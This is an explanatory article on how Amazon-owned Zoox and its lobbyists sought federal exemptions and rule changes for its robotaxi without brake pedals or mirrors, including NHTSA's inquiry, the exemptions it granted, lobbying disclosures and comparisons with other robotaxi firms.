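# Zoox and Amazon lobbying on federal autonomous vehicle legislation and rules

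## Why Zoox's robotaxi needs a change in federal rules

Zoox is a California company that builds and operates a self-driving taxi, or robotaxi. Jesse Levinson and Tim Kentley-Klay founded it in 2014, and Amazon bought it in 2020. Zoox describes itself as an independent subsidiary. In December 2020 it unveiled its vehicle, an electric car that can travel in either direction. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Driverless Car Gets Clearance From Regulator* likens it to a shuttle, with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals.

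Regulators wrote US vehicle safety standards for cars with a human driver, and several of those standards require equipment that Zoox left out of its robotaxi. Zoox and Amazon have lobbied Congress and the U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) on the rules for vehicles without that equipment. Only Congress can make some changes, and the department can make others itself. For three years, though, Zoox maintained that its vehicle was already legal.

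### Who decides whether a car is legal

The rules are the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), numbered requirements that a new vehicle must meet before anyone sells it or uses it on US roads. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of DOT, sets and enforces them. The United States relies on self-certification, so NHTSA does not approve cars. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets every applicable standard and attaches a permanent label saying so. As Zoox (2022) pointed out to the agency, the manufacturer need not send NHTSA any test reports. Any check comes after certification. Under the U.S. Code, a company may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading.

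Federal rules cover the vehicle, and states decide who may operate it, where, and with what permits. Preemption, the displacement of state rules by federal law, sets the boundary. Under section 30103 of the U.S. Code, while an FMVSS is in effect, a state may keep its own standard for the same aspect of performance only if it is identical to the federal one. So California can refuse Zoox a permit to carry passengers, but it cannot excuse Zoox from a federal brake requirement. California also makes compliance with the federal standards a condition for autonomous vehicles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025), so a federal finding against the robotaxi could put its state permission in doubt as well.

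### The pedal and the mirrors

FMVSS 135, the standard for light vehicle brakes, requires a foot-operated brake. Zoox's robotaxi has no brake pedal because a computer applies the brakes. In *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a formal demand for information from September 2022, NHTSA restated its position that a manufacturer cannot certify a vehicle without a brake pedal to the relevant section, S5.3.1. This objection concerns the missing pedal, not how well the robotaxi stops.

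Mirrors raise the same difficulty. The stated purpose of FMVSS 111, in the eCFR's *Standard No. 111; Rear visibility*, is to reduce deaths and injuries that occur when a driver lacks a clear view to the rear. For a passenger car, which is how Zoox chose to classify its vehicle, NHTSA has explained that the standard requires one mirror inside and another outside on the driver's side, both showing objects at their true size. Zoox's automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the vehicle without a human, uses cameras, radar and laser sensors instead, so it has no use for the required mirrors.

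The missing steering wheel does not itself violate federal rules. In March 2022, NHTSA amended its occupant protection standards to allow for vehicles without manual controls, such as a steering wheel and pedals. It warned in the same rule that other standards would probably also have to change before anyone could build a purely computer-driven vehicle for sale without an exemption. Zoox later applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards, which NHTSA listed in the Federal Register (2026). They cover brakes, mirrors, defrosting, windshield wipers, lamps, interior impacts, window glass and crash protection.

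A company can avoid all this by keeping the controls, but Zoox designed its vehicle without them. Waymo, the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built its business on modified ordinary cars, and its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said in January 2025 that it did so because of the federal standards.

### An exemption, a new standard or a new law

That leaves three options. NHTSA can temporarily exempt particular vehicles from the standard. It can also change the standard for everyone, as it proposed to do for FMVSS 135 on 26 June 2026. *How NHTSA’s FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (Shete, 2026) describes that change. The third option is for Congress to pass a statute. Only Congress can change the legal limits on exemptions, which is why bills to raise them matter so much to Zoox.

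A company in Zoox's position can seek two kinds of exemption. A demonstration exemption, under 49 U.S.C. 30114, lets it run noncompliant vehicles for research or demonstration. A Part 555 exemption, named for the regulation that implements 49 U.S.C. 30113, allows commercial use of a limited number of them. The legal tests are very different. NHTSA, using power delegated by the Secretary of Transportation, can grant a demonstration exemption on whatever terms it considers necessary for the purpose, without having to make a finding about safety.

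For a Part 555 exemption, NHTSA must find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the vehicle safety law. It must also find that one of four grounds in the U.S. Code applies:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or field-test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
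- The exemption would help to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would stop the manufacturer from selling a vehicle that is, overall, at least as safe as nonexempt vehicles.

Zoox used the last of these, which requires comparing whole vehicles, so a car without mirrors can qualify if the rest of its design makes up for their absence. The hardship ground has no cap on exempt vehicles, but it is open only to manufacturers that build no more than 10,000 vehicles a year, and it would be odd for an Amazon subsidiary to claim financial hardship. An exemption on any of the other three grounds can cover at most 2,500 vehicles sold in the United States in any 12-month period (the exemption cap). Zoox keeps its vehicles instead of selling them, but it framed its commercial application around the same figure.

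| | Demonstration exemption | Part 555 exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Terms necessary for research, demonstration or another listed purpose | Public interest, plus one of four grounds |
| Public comment | Not required by the statute | Required |
| Permitted use | The listed purposes; in Zoox's case, no revenue-generating fares | Sale or commercial service |
| Number of vehicles | No limit in the statute; NHTSA sets one case by case | 2,500 in any 12 months, except on the hardship ground |
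| Duration | No limit in the statute; one year for Zoox | Two years, or three for hardship; renewable on reapplication |

Since December 2015, the law has also let manufacturers put noncompliant vehicles on the road solely for testing, without asking for an exemption, if they were already distributing certified vehicles in the United States by that date. Zoox built its first prototype that year and did not certify its robotaxi until 2022, so it could not use this route.

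### Zoox certifies the robotaxi

On 30 June 2022 Zoox attached a label to the robotaxi certifying that it met all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Zoox had told NHTSA of its plan that spring and invited officials to visit. In September the agency responded with the Special Order, a set of twenty requests that Zoox had to answer or risk civil penalties. Among other things, NHTSA asked how a vehicle with no apparent brake pedal could comply with a rule that requires one.

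Zoox replied on 7 November 2022 in a letter that its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, signed under penalty of perjury. Zoox argued that because the statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, a standard should prescribe what a vehicle achieves and leave the design to the manufacturer. Where an FMVSS seemed to require particular equipment, the company considered the requirement's safety purpose and how it applied to an autonomous vehicle.

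It also had precedents. In 1999, NHTSA interpreted FMVSS 102 to permit an engine start/stop system that violated the standard's literal text, until the agency could update the wording. In a 2016 letter, it interpreted a phrase about the brake being "depressed" to allow the vehicle to apply the brake itself.

Zoox reported that it could test against twenty standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written, and against four more with minor adjustments. For three, it devised its own procedures for applying the controls. In doing so, it relied on a December 2020 notice in which NHTSA accepted that a manufacturer acting in good faith may certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot run the exact test on it.

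That notice is awkward for Zoox because NHTSA also cited it, to argue that nobody can certify a car without a brake pedal to S5.3.1. The two positions are compatible because a manufacturer may check whether a vehicle meets a requirement without using the test procedure, but NHTSA reads the pedal as the requirement itself. Zoox knew the agency's view, since it had filed a public comment disagreeing with it in January 2021, well before it certified anything.

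The precedents also have a weakness. In both, NHTSA interpreted the standards in response to a request, whereas Zoox made its own interpretation and then informed the agency. This was not improper in itself, because self-certification leaves the initial judgment to the manufacturer, but a company takes a considerable risk when its certification contradicts the regulator's published interpretation.

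### Inquiry AQ23001

On 3 March 2023, NHTSA opened an audit query (AQ23001) into the process and data behind Zoox's certification. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on test procedures it had created itself, or on its own decisions that certain standards did not apply. Zoox first drove the robotaxi on public roads that same year, in Foster City and Las Vegas.

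In 2024 three NHTSA employees carried out an inspection at Zoox's Las Vegas facility. Their report, which the agency sent to Zoox in December, listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. These included missing brake pedals, mirrors, wipers and defoggers. NHTSA did not publish the report, but The Washington Post obtained a copy through public records requests to state regulators. The Philadelphia Inquirer published the Post's account in March 2025.

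Zoox stood by its certification. It told the newspaper that the discussions concerned equipment that makes sense for human drivers but not for a vehicle no human can drive. That fairly describes the pedal and the mirrors, but the inspectors also concluded that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass, which matters to passengers in a crash whether or not a human is driving. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called the windshield problem "a big screwup".

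Outside experts disagreed about the report's significance. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, cautioned that the findings did not show the vehicle was unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software drove. But he doubted that California could keep letting Zoox test without a federal exemption. Koopman's description is a little unfair, because Zoox had told NHTSA about its plans in advance, though it had not waited for the agency to agree.

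The state problem arose in practice in California. On 19 December 2024, the same month as the inspection report, Zoox asked the state's utilities commission, which issues permits to passenger carriers, to excuse the robotaxi from some of the commission's requirements. To support the request, Zoox said the vehicle was certified to all applicable FMVSS. It had to return to the commission in August 2025, after the federal position had changed (Zoox, 2025).

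### The demonstration exemption

On 5 June 2025, Zoox applied for an exemption without fully conceding that it needed one. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles "in good faith under a reasonable and logical reading of the FMVSS". It acknowledged that NHTSA read the standards differently and said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". In a footnote, Zoox argued that NHTSA had already accepted that some manual controls were unnecessary, which arguably made the rest ambiguous, and said it believed the agency could resolve the ambiguity with an interpretation. NHTSA responded that only an exemption would suffice.

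Zoox expected to keep its existing robotaxis on the road while NHTSA considered the request, and expected a grant to settle the concerns in AQ23001. It asked for an exemption of at least 52 weeks, starting in Foster City, San Francisco and the Las Vegas area, with Austin and Miami to follow. It offered not to collect revenue directly from fares in its app, but argued in a footnote that the law did not expressly prohibit commercial activity under a demonstration exemption.

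NHTSA (2025) granted the request on 4 August 2025, with 28 conditions. It could do so because its AV Framework of April 2025 had opened demonstration exemptions, previously reserved for imports, to US-built vehicles. Also on 4 August, NHTSA closed AQ23001 with a summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), in which it called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles instead of seeking "an available exemption". But the exemption available in 2022 was Part 555, and as of March 2025 NHTSA had never granted one to an autonomous passenger vehicle.

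NHTSA required Zoox to remove or cover every statement that the vehicles met all applicable FMVSS, add labels disclosing the exemption, and tell passengers about it before they boarded. Zoox did not have to concede that its original certification was wrong. The closing summary contains no final finding of noncompliance, no recall and no penalty, and NHTSA gave the exemption as its reason for ending the inquiry. The exemption covered all 64 vehicles involved except some 2023 models that Zoox had already taken off public roads.

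The exemption was narrow. Zoox could operate no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had reported on a full month of driving, supplied further data and met with NHTSA. The exemption did not cover Austin or Miami, and it limited speeds to 40 mph in Foster City, 25 mph in San Francisco and 45 mph in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Zoox could not operate in heavy rain or in wind above 25 mph. The exemption would expire on 4 August 2026, and the agency could revoke it sooner.

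The most important restriction was that Zoox could not charge for transport. Zoox had offered not to collect fares through its app, but NHTSA wrote a broader condition that barred any transport in exchange for revenue-generating fares, including delivery fees built into a subscription or the price of goods. Zoox could demonstrate its robotaxi under those terms, but could not run a commercial service. On 22 August 2025, eighteen days after the grant, it applied for the Part 555 exemption that would let it charge. That exemption took effect on 31 July 2026.

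## What Zoox and Amazon disclose about their lobbying

In the last three months of 2025, while NHTSA was considering Zoox's application for a Part 555 exemption, Zoox paid the law firm K&L Gates about $60,000 to lobby on autonomous vehicles. K&L Gates (2026) disclosed the following January that it had contacted NHTSA, DOT, the White House and both houses of Congress. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires registered lobbying firms and companies with their own lobbyists to file a public report every quarter.

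### How to read a lobbying report

A quarterly lobbying report lists the amount earned or spent, the issues, the lobbyists who worked on each issue and the government bodies they contacted. An outside firm reports its income from a client. A company with its own lobbyists reports its expenses, which include whatever it pays outside firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice.

Filers give a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, according to the standard form Amazon used for its *Lobbying Report* (2026). K&L Gates's $60,000 could therefore be anything from about $55,000 to $65,000. Companies also choose among three accounting methods, one based on the Act's definition of lobbying and two on definitions in tax law, so their totals are not always strictly comparable.

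Filers do not divide the money by issue, but some websites do. Congress.wiki, which compiles lobbying data, splits each sum evenly among the issues in a filing. This is a guess, and likely a bad one for a company with as many interests as Amazon. Filers also don't have to name the officials they met or disclose what they asked for. A filing can show that K&L Gates lobbied NHTSA about autonomous vehicles for Zoox, but not that it asked for a particular exemption.

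The Act also excludes much of what people would ordinarily call lobbying. Under 2 U.S.C. 1602, lobbying contacts do not include written comments in a public proceeding, written petitions for agency action that must be a matter of public record under agency procedures, or responses that an agency compels. Zoox's Part 555 application fits the exclusion for petitions; NHTSA (2025) published notice of it in September 2025. Zoox's answer to the Special Order is also excluded because it was compulsory.

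A phone call from a Zoox lobbyist to the head of NHTSA in support of the same application would count as lobbying. But the Act covers only such contacts and the work that supports them, so Zoox does not have to report what it spent on writing the application itself. Zoox's most detailed requests to the government are therefore published without their cost.

At an agency such as NHTSA, the Act covers contacts with political appointees and the most senior officials, but generally not with the career engineers and lawyers who examine applications. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact for a client and spending at least 20% of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Under the thresholds in force since January 2025, a company with such an employee must register once its lobbying expenses pass $16,000 a quarter. For an outside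 firm, the threshold is $3,500 in income from the client.

### Zoox's lobbyists

K&L Gates's registration for Zoox took effect on 21 January 2025, about a month after NHTSA sent the company its inspection report. In its filing for the fourth quarter of that year, the firm described the subject as "Issues related to autonomous vehicle technology - no specific legislation." That description could cover the exemption, the revision of the FMVSS, a bill still in draft or all three. The firm listed both chambers of Congress among its contacts, along with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major federal rules before agencies publish them.

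The firm named Thomas Finch Fulton, Scott Gelbman and Varun Jain as lobbyists. Jain, who was new to the Zoox account that quarter, had been a deputy general counsel at DOT, which writes vehicle rules. He had also worked at OMB as an assistant general counsel and as a senior counselor to the head of the office that reviews those rules, and had been a fellow with the Senate Finance Committee.

The filing does not show whether Jain lobbied his former colleagues, because filers list lobbyists and government bodies without stating which lobbyist contacted which body. K&L Gates listed no earlier government posts for Fulton or Gelbman in this filing, but they may have held some, since a filer must disclose such posts only when a lobbyist first works for a client.

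Zoox added a second firm, Ballard Partners, on 15 February 2026. Congress.wiki lists Brian Ballard, Micah Ketchel and Tucker Knott as the lobbyists, and gives the subject as guidance and advocacy on regulations for autonomous vehicles. It lists no payments or government bodies contacted, because firms disclose those details in their quarterly reports, not when they register a client.

| Period | K&L Gates's income from Zoox | Ballard Partners' income from Zoox |
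|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not yet registered for Zoox | Not yet registered for Zoox |
| First quarter of 2025 | — | Not yet registered for Zoox |
| Second quarter of 2025 | — | Not yet registered for Zoox |
| Third quarter of 2025 | — | Not yet registered for Zoox |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $60,000 | Not yet registered for Zoox |
| First quarter of 2026 | — | — |
| Second quarter of 2026 | — | — |
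| Third quarter of 2026 | — | — |

A dash marks a missing figure, not a zero. The table covers only these two firms, and Zoox may have used others in 2024. Zoox's annual spending can't be calculated by multiplying the one known figure by four.

It is also unclear whether Zoox files federal reports in its own name. In March 2025 it advertised for a *Senior Federal Policy and Regulatory Affairs Manager* (2025) to lead its work with Congress and federal regulators, manage outside consultants and represent it in trade associations. Zoox offered base pay of $129,000 to $186,000 a year and preferred candidates with experience at DOT, NHTSA or the congressional committees that oversee autonomous vehicles. Someone doing that job as described could easily meet the Act's definition of a lobbyist, in which case Zoox would probably have to register.

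The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Zoox, Inc* page lists the company under its own name as an employer of lobbyists in Washington State. Federal lobbying reports do not cover state lobbying.

### Amazon's totals

Amazon reported $4.59 million in lobbying expenses for the fourth quarter of 2025, more than 75 times what K&L Gates received from Zoox. That total covers lobbying in 22 subject areas, including postal rates, telehealth, music licensing and cloud computing for the intelligence agencies. Autonomous vehicles appear once, in the transportation entry, alongside community infrastructure, hazardous materials, supply chains and maritime transport.

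Amazon listed six lobbyists for that entry and reported contacts with both houses of Congress, DOT, the Treasury and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. It did not list NHTSA separately, as K&L Gates did, though a filer could consider NHTSA covered by DOT. Amazon also did not specify whether "autonomous vehicles" meant robotaxis, delivery vans or trucks, all of which could matter to a company with a large delivery business. The report does not mention Zoox.

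If the $4.59 million were split evenly among the 22 subjects, about $209,000 would go to transportation, which includes much more than autonomous vehicles. The actual amount spent on autonomous vehicles could be much lower or higher.

Amazon had already listed autonomous vehicles in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the first quarter of 2025, before Zoox applied for either exemption. That entry also covered e-bikes and port congestion. Amazon contacted the same bodies.

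Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* reports about $17.73 million in federal lobbying for 2025. Amazon spent about $9.66 million more on government relations in the states and Washington, D.C. It remains a large spender, but *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent the most of the big technology companies in the third quarter of 2026, at $5.9 million.

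Amazon does not disclose whether the $17.73 million includes Zoox's lobbying, but some clues suggest the two keep separate accounts. Amazon files as Amazon.com Services LLC and names only that company as the client, while K&L Gates names Zoox as its client. Amazon also publishes a list of organizations that its public policy office paid $10,000 or more, and the list omits the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group that Zoox belongs to. The simplest explanation is that Zoox pays its own dues, so it may well pay its own lobbyists too.

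This is not conclusive, because Amazon could still count a subsidiary's spending in its total. Whether Amazon includes K&L Gates's work makes little difference, because $60,000 is about 1.3% of Amazon's total for the same quarter. Either way, $17.73 million is not the cost of Amazon's campaign for robotaxis.

### Waymo, Uber and Tesla

Waymo is a better comparison because autonomous vehicles are its whole business. Legilist, a website that compiles lobbying filings, lists Waymo's quarterly lobbying expenses through the first quarter of 2026. Ars Technica's *Waymo doubles spending on lobbying in robotaxi battle with Uber* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure.

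| Waymo's federal lobbying expenses | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $380,000 | $460,000 | $420,000 | $480,000 |
| 2025 | $520,000 | $520,000 | $520,000 | $660,000 |
| 2026 | $930,000 | More than $1 million | — | — |

In the fourth quarter of 2025, Waymo spent 11 times as much on lobbying as Zoox paid K&L Gates. This compares Waymo's total lobbying spending with a single firm's income from Zoox, so it overstates the gap if Zoox had other lobbying costs. Ars Technica also found a gap in the second quarter of 2026, when Waymo spent well more than either Zoox or Tesla and close to what Uber spent.

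Zoox spends much less than Waymo, which is a little surprising because Waymo's cars keep their manual controls and have less need of an exemption. One explanation is that Waymo wants much more than permission to omit a steering wheel. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the first quarter lists vehicle safety, accessibility, data privacy, connected vehicle technology, global supply chains and the regulation of autonomous vehicles. Waymo also contacted the Labor Department, the Federal Communications Commission and the U.S. Trade Representative.

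These descriptions are more informative than K&L Gates's single line for Zoox, though Waymo named no bills either. Waymo's lobbyists also include former officials. Tiffany Moore was an assistant U.S. trade representative, and Larry Calhoun was a deputy assistant trade representative and a chief of staff in two congressional offices.

Zoox was not unusual in adding a second lobbying firm. Congress was drafting a highway bill that could include rules for autonomous vehicles, and Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026) reported in February that the industry as a whole was lobbying more. Zoox hired Ballard Partners within two weeks of that report. In May 2026 Waymo added an outside firm, Greenberg Traurig. According to Legis1, a political data service, the firm assigned four lobbyists, three of whom had worked for members of Congress or on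 the staff of the House transportation committee.

*Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) describes Uber's campaign in Washington and New Jersey for a "hybrid network" rule, which would require driverless cars to share a platform with human drivers. Waymo wants a faster route to fully driverless service. More lobbying by the robotaxi industry therefore does not necessarily help Zoox, because some of it seeks different policies. Uber and Tesla also lobby the federal government on many other issues, so their totals, like Amazon's, would not isolate spending on robotaxis.

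Federal figures can also leave out most of a company's lobbying spending. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, put the two companies' combined spending on lobbying New York State officials at more than $15 million in the first half of 2026. That is far more than Waymo's federal total for the same months, but much of it had little to do with robotaxis. An Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to insurance law reported $12.7 million.

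### The trade associations

In September 2024, Zoox joined the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers and their suppliers. The Alliance lobbies on a wide range of car industry issues, from chemicals to emissions credits. It also comments on rules for autonomous vehicles. Less than a month after announcing that Zoox had joined, it commented on California's draft regulations for these vehicles.

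Amazon's list of payments includes AVIA, the trade group for companies developing self-driving vehicles, so Amazon gave it at least $10,000 in 2025. The list does not give exact amounts, and a payment by the parent company does not establish that Zoox itself is a member.

Amazon also paid several broader groups, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association and two technology industry groups, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. But the list has hundreds of names and is a poor guide to which groups speak for Zoox. It includes the Consumer Federation of America and the National Association of City Transportation Officials, neither of which is an industry lobby. Amazon warns that it may not agree with every position of the groups it supports, so an association's request to Congress does not necessarily reflect Amazon's position, let alone Zoox's.

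Some of this work doesn't look much like lobbying. In 2025 an educational group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), held a workshop on autonomous vehicles for Capitol Hill staff, with the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and K&L Gates as partners (PAVE, 2026). The Alliance is Zoox's trade association and K&L Gates is its lobbying firm, but both have many other members or clients, and nothing indicates that they were acting for Zoox at the workshop.

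## The Department of Transportation's exemption and revised safety standards

When Zoox applied in August 2025 for permission to charge for rides, NHTSA had two plans for vehicles without manual controls. The Biden administration had proposed AV STEP, a voluntary review program, five days before leaving office in January. The Trump administration had announced the AV Framework in April.

### AV STEP and the AV Framework

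NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) would have let a company volunteer its vehicles for federal evaluation and oversight. The company would have had to report data to NHTSA and disclose information to the public, and independent assessors would have helped judge safety. In return, the company might have received exemptions from the FMVSS, as the law firm Crowell explains in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The program could have benefited Zoox, which needed an exemption, much more than a company whose cars already complied.

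Industry groups objected to the program's terms. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which Zoox had joined four months before the proposal, told NHTSA that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefit for most potential applicants. The ACES Mobility Coalition also objected to the reporting, and to new restrictions on operations. The National Safety Council wanted NHTSA to make the program mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about how much to leave to the states.

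NHTSA withdrew AV STEP in June 2026. According to Crowell, the agency had wanted to oversee a substantial volume of automated driving but concluded from the comments that few companies would take part. NHTSA's stated reasons were therefore based on what the industry told it. But the Alliance represents carmakers and suppliers in general, so its comment doesn't establish what Zoox wanted.

The AV Framework is a set of changes to how NHTSA uses its existing powers, not a program that companies join. The agency describes the changes in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The framework began with wider access to demonstration exemptions, under which Zoox received its first exemption. In June 2025 NHTSA announced a faster procedure for Part 555 exemptions, and in 2026 it began proposing changes to the FMVSS.

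NHTSA sets separate conditions for each exemption. Companies must also report certain crashes under a standing order, which the agency trimmed on the day it announced the framework. Even under the trimmed order, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025.

The change to Part 555 mattered most to Zoox. NHTSA had left earlier petitions for autonomous vehicles undecided for years, according to a March report in Carrier Management (2026). NHTSA attributes part of the delay to writing one fixed set of terms for a vehicle's whole life, which required it to guess what the software might do years later. Now it can include a permanent condition in the grant that the vehicles must follow a separate operational authorization. The first authorization covers what the vehicle can do today, and the company can ask NHTSA for another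 if it later wants to do more.

Letting NHTSA change the operating terms by letter is a sensible way to regulate software that changes every few months, but it also moves some important decisions out of the public proceeding. The public can comment on a petition. For later changes to the terms, NHTSA has promised only to publish its letters.

### Zoox's petition

Zoox petitioned for a two-year exemption from parts of eight safety standards, covering up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), NHTSA then asked for more information about the vehicle, its driving system and its operations. Zoox answered in January 2026, and on 11 March NHTSA invited public comment. Zoox requested confidentiality for some of the material, so the public docket contains redacted versions.

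Because Zoox sought an exemption on the basis of overall safety, it had to defend the safety of the robotaxi as a whole and explain why certain design features could not meet specific requirements.

For example, the brake standard, FMVSS 135, requires a pedal and specifies how quickly a car must stop. Zoox told NHTSA that it left out the pedal because no human would ever drive the vehicle. Software sends the braking command instead.

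Leaving out the brake pedal does not reduce stopping power if the brakes perform as well as the standard requires. It may also remove a hazard, since a passenger could press a pedal by accident or on purpose and interfere with the driving system.

This is a good argument about the pedal, but it doesn't show that the software will brake when it should. The standard has never covered whether human drivers brake when they should either, because states license drivers separately. There is no federal driving test for automated driving systems, so a regulator can be confident that the robotaxi will stop in time once it receives the command to brake without knowing how reliably the software will give that command.

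### Supporters and opponents

The public docket lists 120 comments. Two of the supportive comments came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association, both of which Amazon paid in 2025.

Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) cited the Chamber's own estimate in *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* that widespread use of autonomous passenger vehicles could prevent 12,000 deaths a year. That estimate has little bearing on a petition for at most 2,500 vehicles a year from one company. Crenshaw also warned about Chinese competition and expressed confidence that the robotaxi met or exceeded the performance requirements of the existing standards, but left the safety evaluation to NHTSA.

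Petricone and Negatu (2026), writing for the Consumer Technology Association, expected the decision to matter to other manufacturers of purpose-built vehicles. They asked NHTSA to keep granting exemptions and to modernize the FMVSS. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, supported exemptions under defined conditions.

The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market research organization, made the most developed case for the petition. It argued that requirements for pedals, mirrors and wipers reflect an assumption that a person is driving, and that regulators should judge safety outcomes instead. It considered an exemption a reasonable middle course between banning a design and leaving its maker unsupervised, because the applicant has to demonstrate safety and NHTSA gets real-world data it can use to write better standards.

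The Transportation Trades Department, AFL-CIO, wanted NHTSA to write the standards first, in *Zoox Petition for Exemption TTD Comments* (2026). The department is a federation of transportation unions, including those of public transit workers. It warned that granting the exemption would invite many similar petitions and make Zoox's terms the de facto standard for autonomous vehicles. It quoted NHTSA's guidance that exemptions are not meant to excuse noncompliance merely because a standard conflicts with a manufacturer's preferred design. The same guidance suggests that a petition to change the rules may be better for a vehicle substantially different from anything on the road.

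The objection is fair in that Zoox chose its design. But the legal ground Zoox used concerns how safe the finished vehicle is, not whether the company could have built a more conventional one. The federation's letter also cites the wrong legal test. It describes the test as safety equal to the standard's, which applies to a new safety feature, but Zoox had to meet the test for the vehicle's overall safety.

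The unions' practical objections were more specific:

- Passengers might be unable to get out after a crash or system failure.
- The petition gave too little detail about the places, weather and traffic in which the robotaxi could operate safely.
- Its dependence on software and remote connections exposed it to hacking.

If NHTSA granted the petition anyway, the federation wanted it to require Zoox to keep control of its vehicles, report on its safety workforce and get approval before changing where or how the vehicles operated. It also wanted data on malfunctions, remote interventions and lost connections. Finally, it wanted a ban on marketing the robotaxi to public transit agencies, a condition that would protect its members' jobs at least as much as passengers.

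### The grant

NHTSA announced the exemption on 30 July 2026, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied. As Zoox had requested, the exemption lasts two years, applies to 2,500 vehicles a year and covers eight standards. NHTSA (2026) accepted Zoox's argument that the robotaxi was at least as safe overall as a compliant vehicle, rejecting the unions' conclusion that the petition fell short of that threshold.

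NHTSA pursued exemptions and new standards at the same time. It announced the grant together with further work on the standards in *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, and suggested that individual exemptions might become unnecessary once it finished revising them. But the unions were right to expect more petitions, since NHTSA was already reviewing one from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

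The unions got part of what they wanted on operating limits. NHTSA made the exemption subject to operational authorizations, so Zoox needs the agency's permission to go beyond the terms of its current authorization. For emergencies, Zoox had added a rescue sheet, an emergency response guide and first-responder training material to the docket in January, before the unions commented.

The other conditions also overlap with the unions' list. Zoox cannot sell the vehicles to the public, which helps keep them under its control. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on roads, and all its remote operators must be in the United States, according to a July report in Carrier Management (2026). Carscoops (2026) adds that Zoox must publish a map of where its vehicles operate.

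NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview that the robotaxi's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. NHTSA will adjust the conditions of the exemption based on how the vehicles behave, and Morrison said the agency could withdraw it over major safety issues.

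NHTSA had no federal standard for driving performance against which to certify the software. The exemption's conditions instead let the agency monitor how the robotaxi drives and restrict it if necessary, but only after it is carrying passengers.

Zoox had already recalled the software on all 105 of its vehicles weeks before the grant, as Tolomia (2026) notes in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*. A fleet of that size was far below the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, which Congress was considering raising.

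Zoox had built its existing fleet before the exemption took effect, which raised another problem. When it granted the exemption, NHTSA also announced an interim final rule that lets the administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built earlier. The rule applies to manufacturers generally, but Zoox was an obvious beneficiary.

When Zoox received the federal exemption, it was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to meet their requirements for paid rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

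### Rewriting the standards

Zoox wanted more than a temporary exemption. At a department forum in March 2026, its chief executive, Aicha Evans, welcomed progress on the petition but wanted to "take it all the way and modernize the standard itself". The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Hosts First-Ever National AV Safety Forum* (2026) also quotes her complaint that each state had slightly different requirements. She hoped for one federal standard that would apply everywhere.

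NHTSA published its proposal for the brake standard on 26 June 2026. The requirement for a foot pedal would apply only to vehicles with manual controls. A vehicle without them could use an electronic command to apply the brakes if onboard systems controlled the braking. Crowell explains that NHTSA would keep the required stopping distances but change how they are measured for vehicles without a pedal. The measurement would start when the driving system transmits the braking command, rather than when someone applies force to a pedal.

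Another proposed change would require the brake warning light, which now must be visible to the driver, to be visible from every seat. NHTSA also asked whether an app notification might warn passengers better. The agency would stop requiring friction-type parking brakes in any car, but a parking brake would still have to hold the vehicle on a 20 percent slope for five minutes, facing uphill or downhill, and stay engaged by mechanical means alone.

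NHTSA originally set a comment deadline of 27 July, then extended it by 30 days at the request of the law firm Varnum (NHTSA, 2026). The pedal requirement stays in force until a final rule takes effect (Sidley, *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

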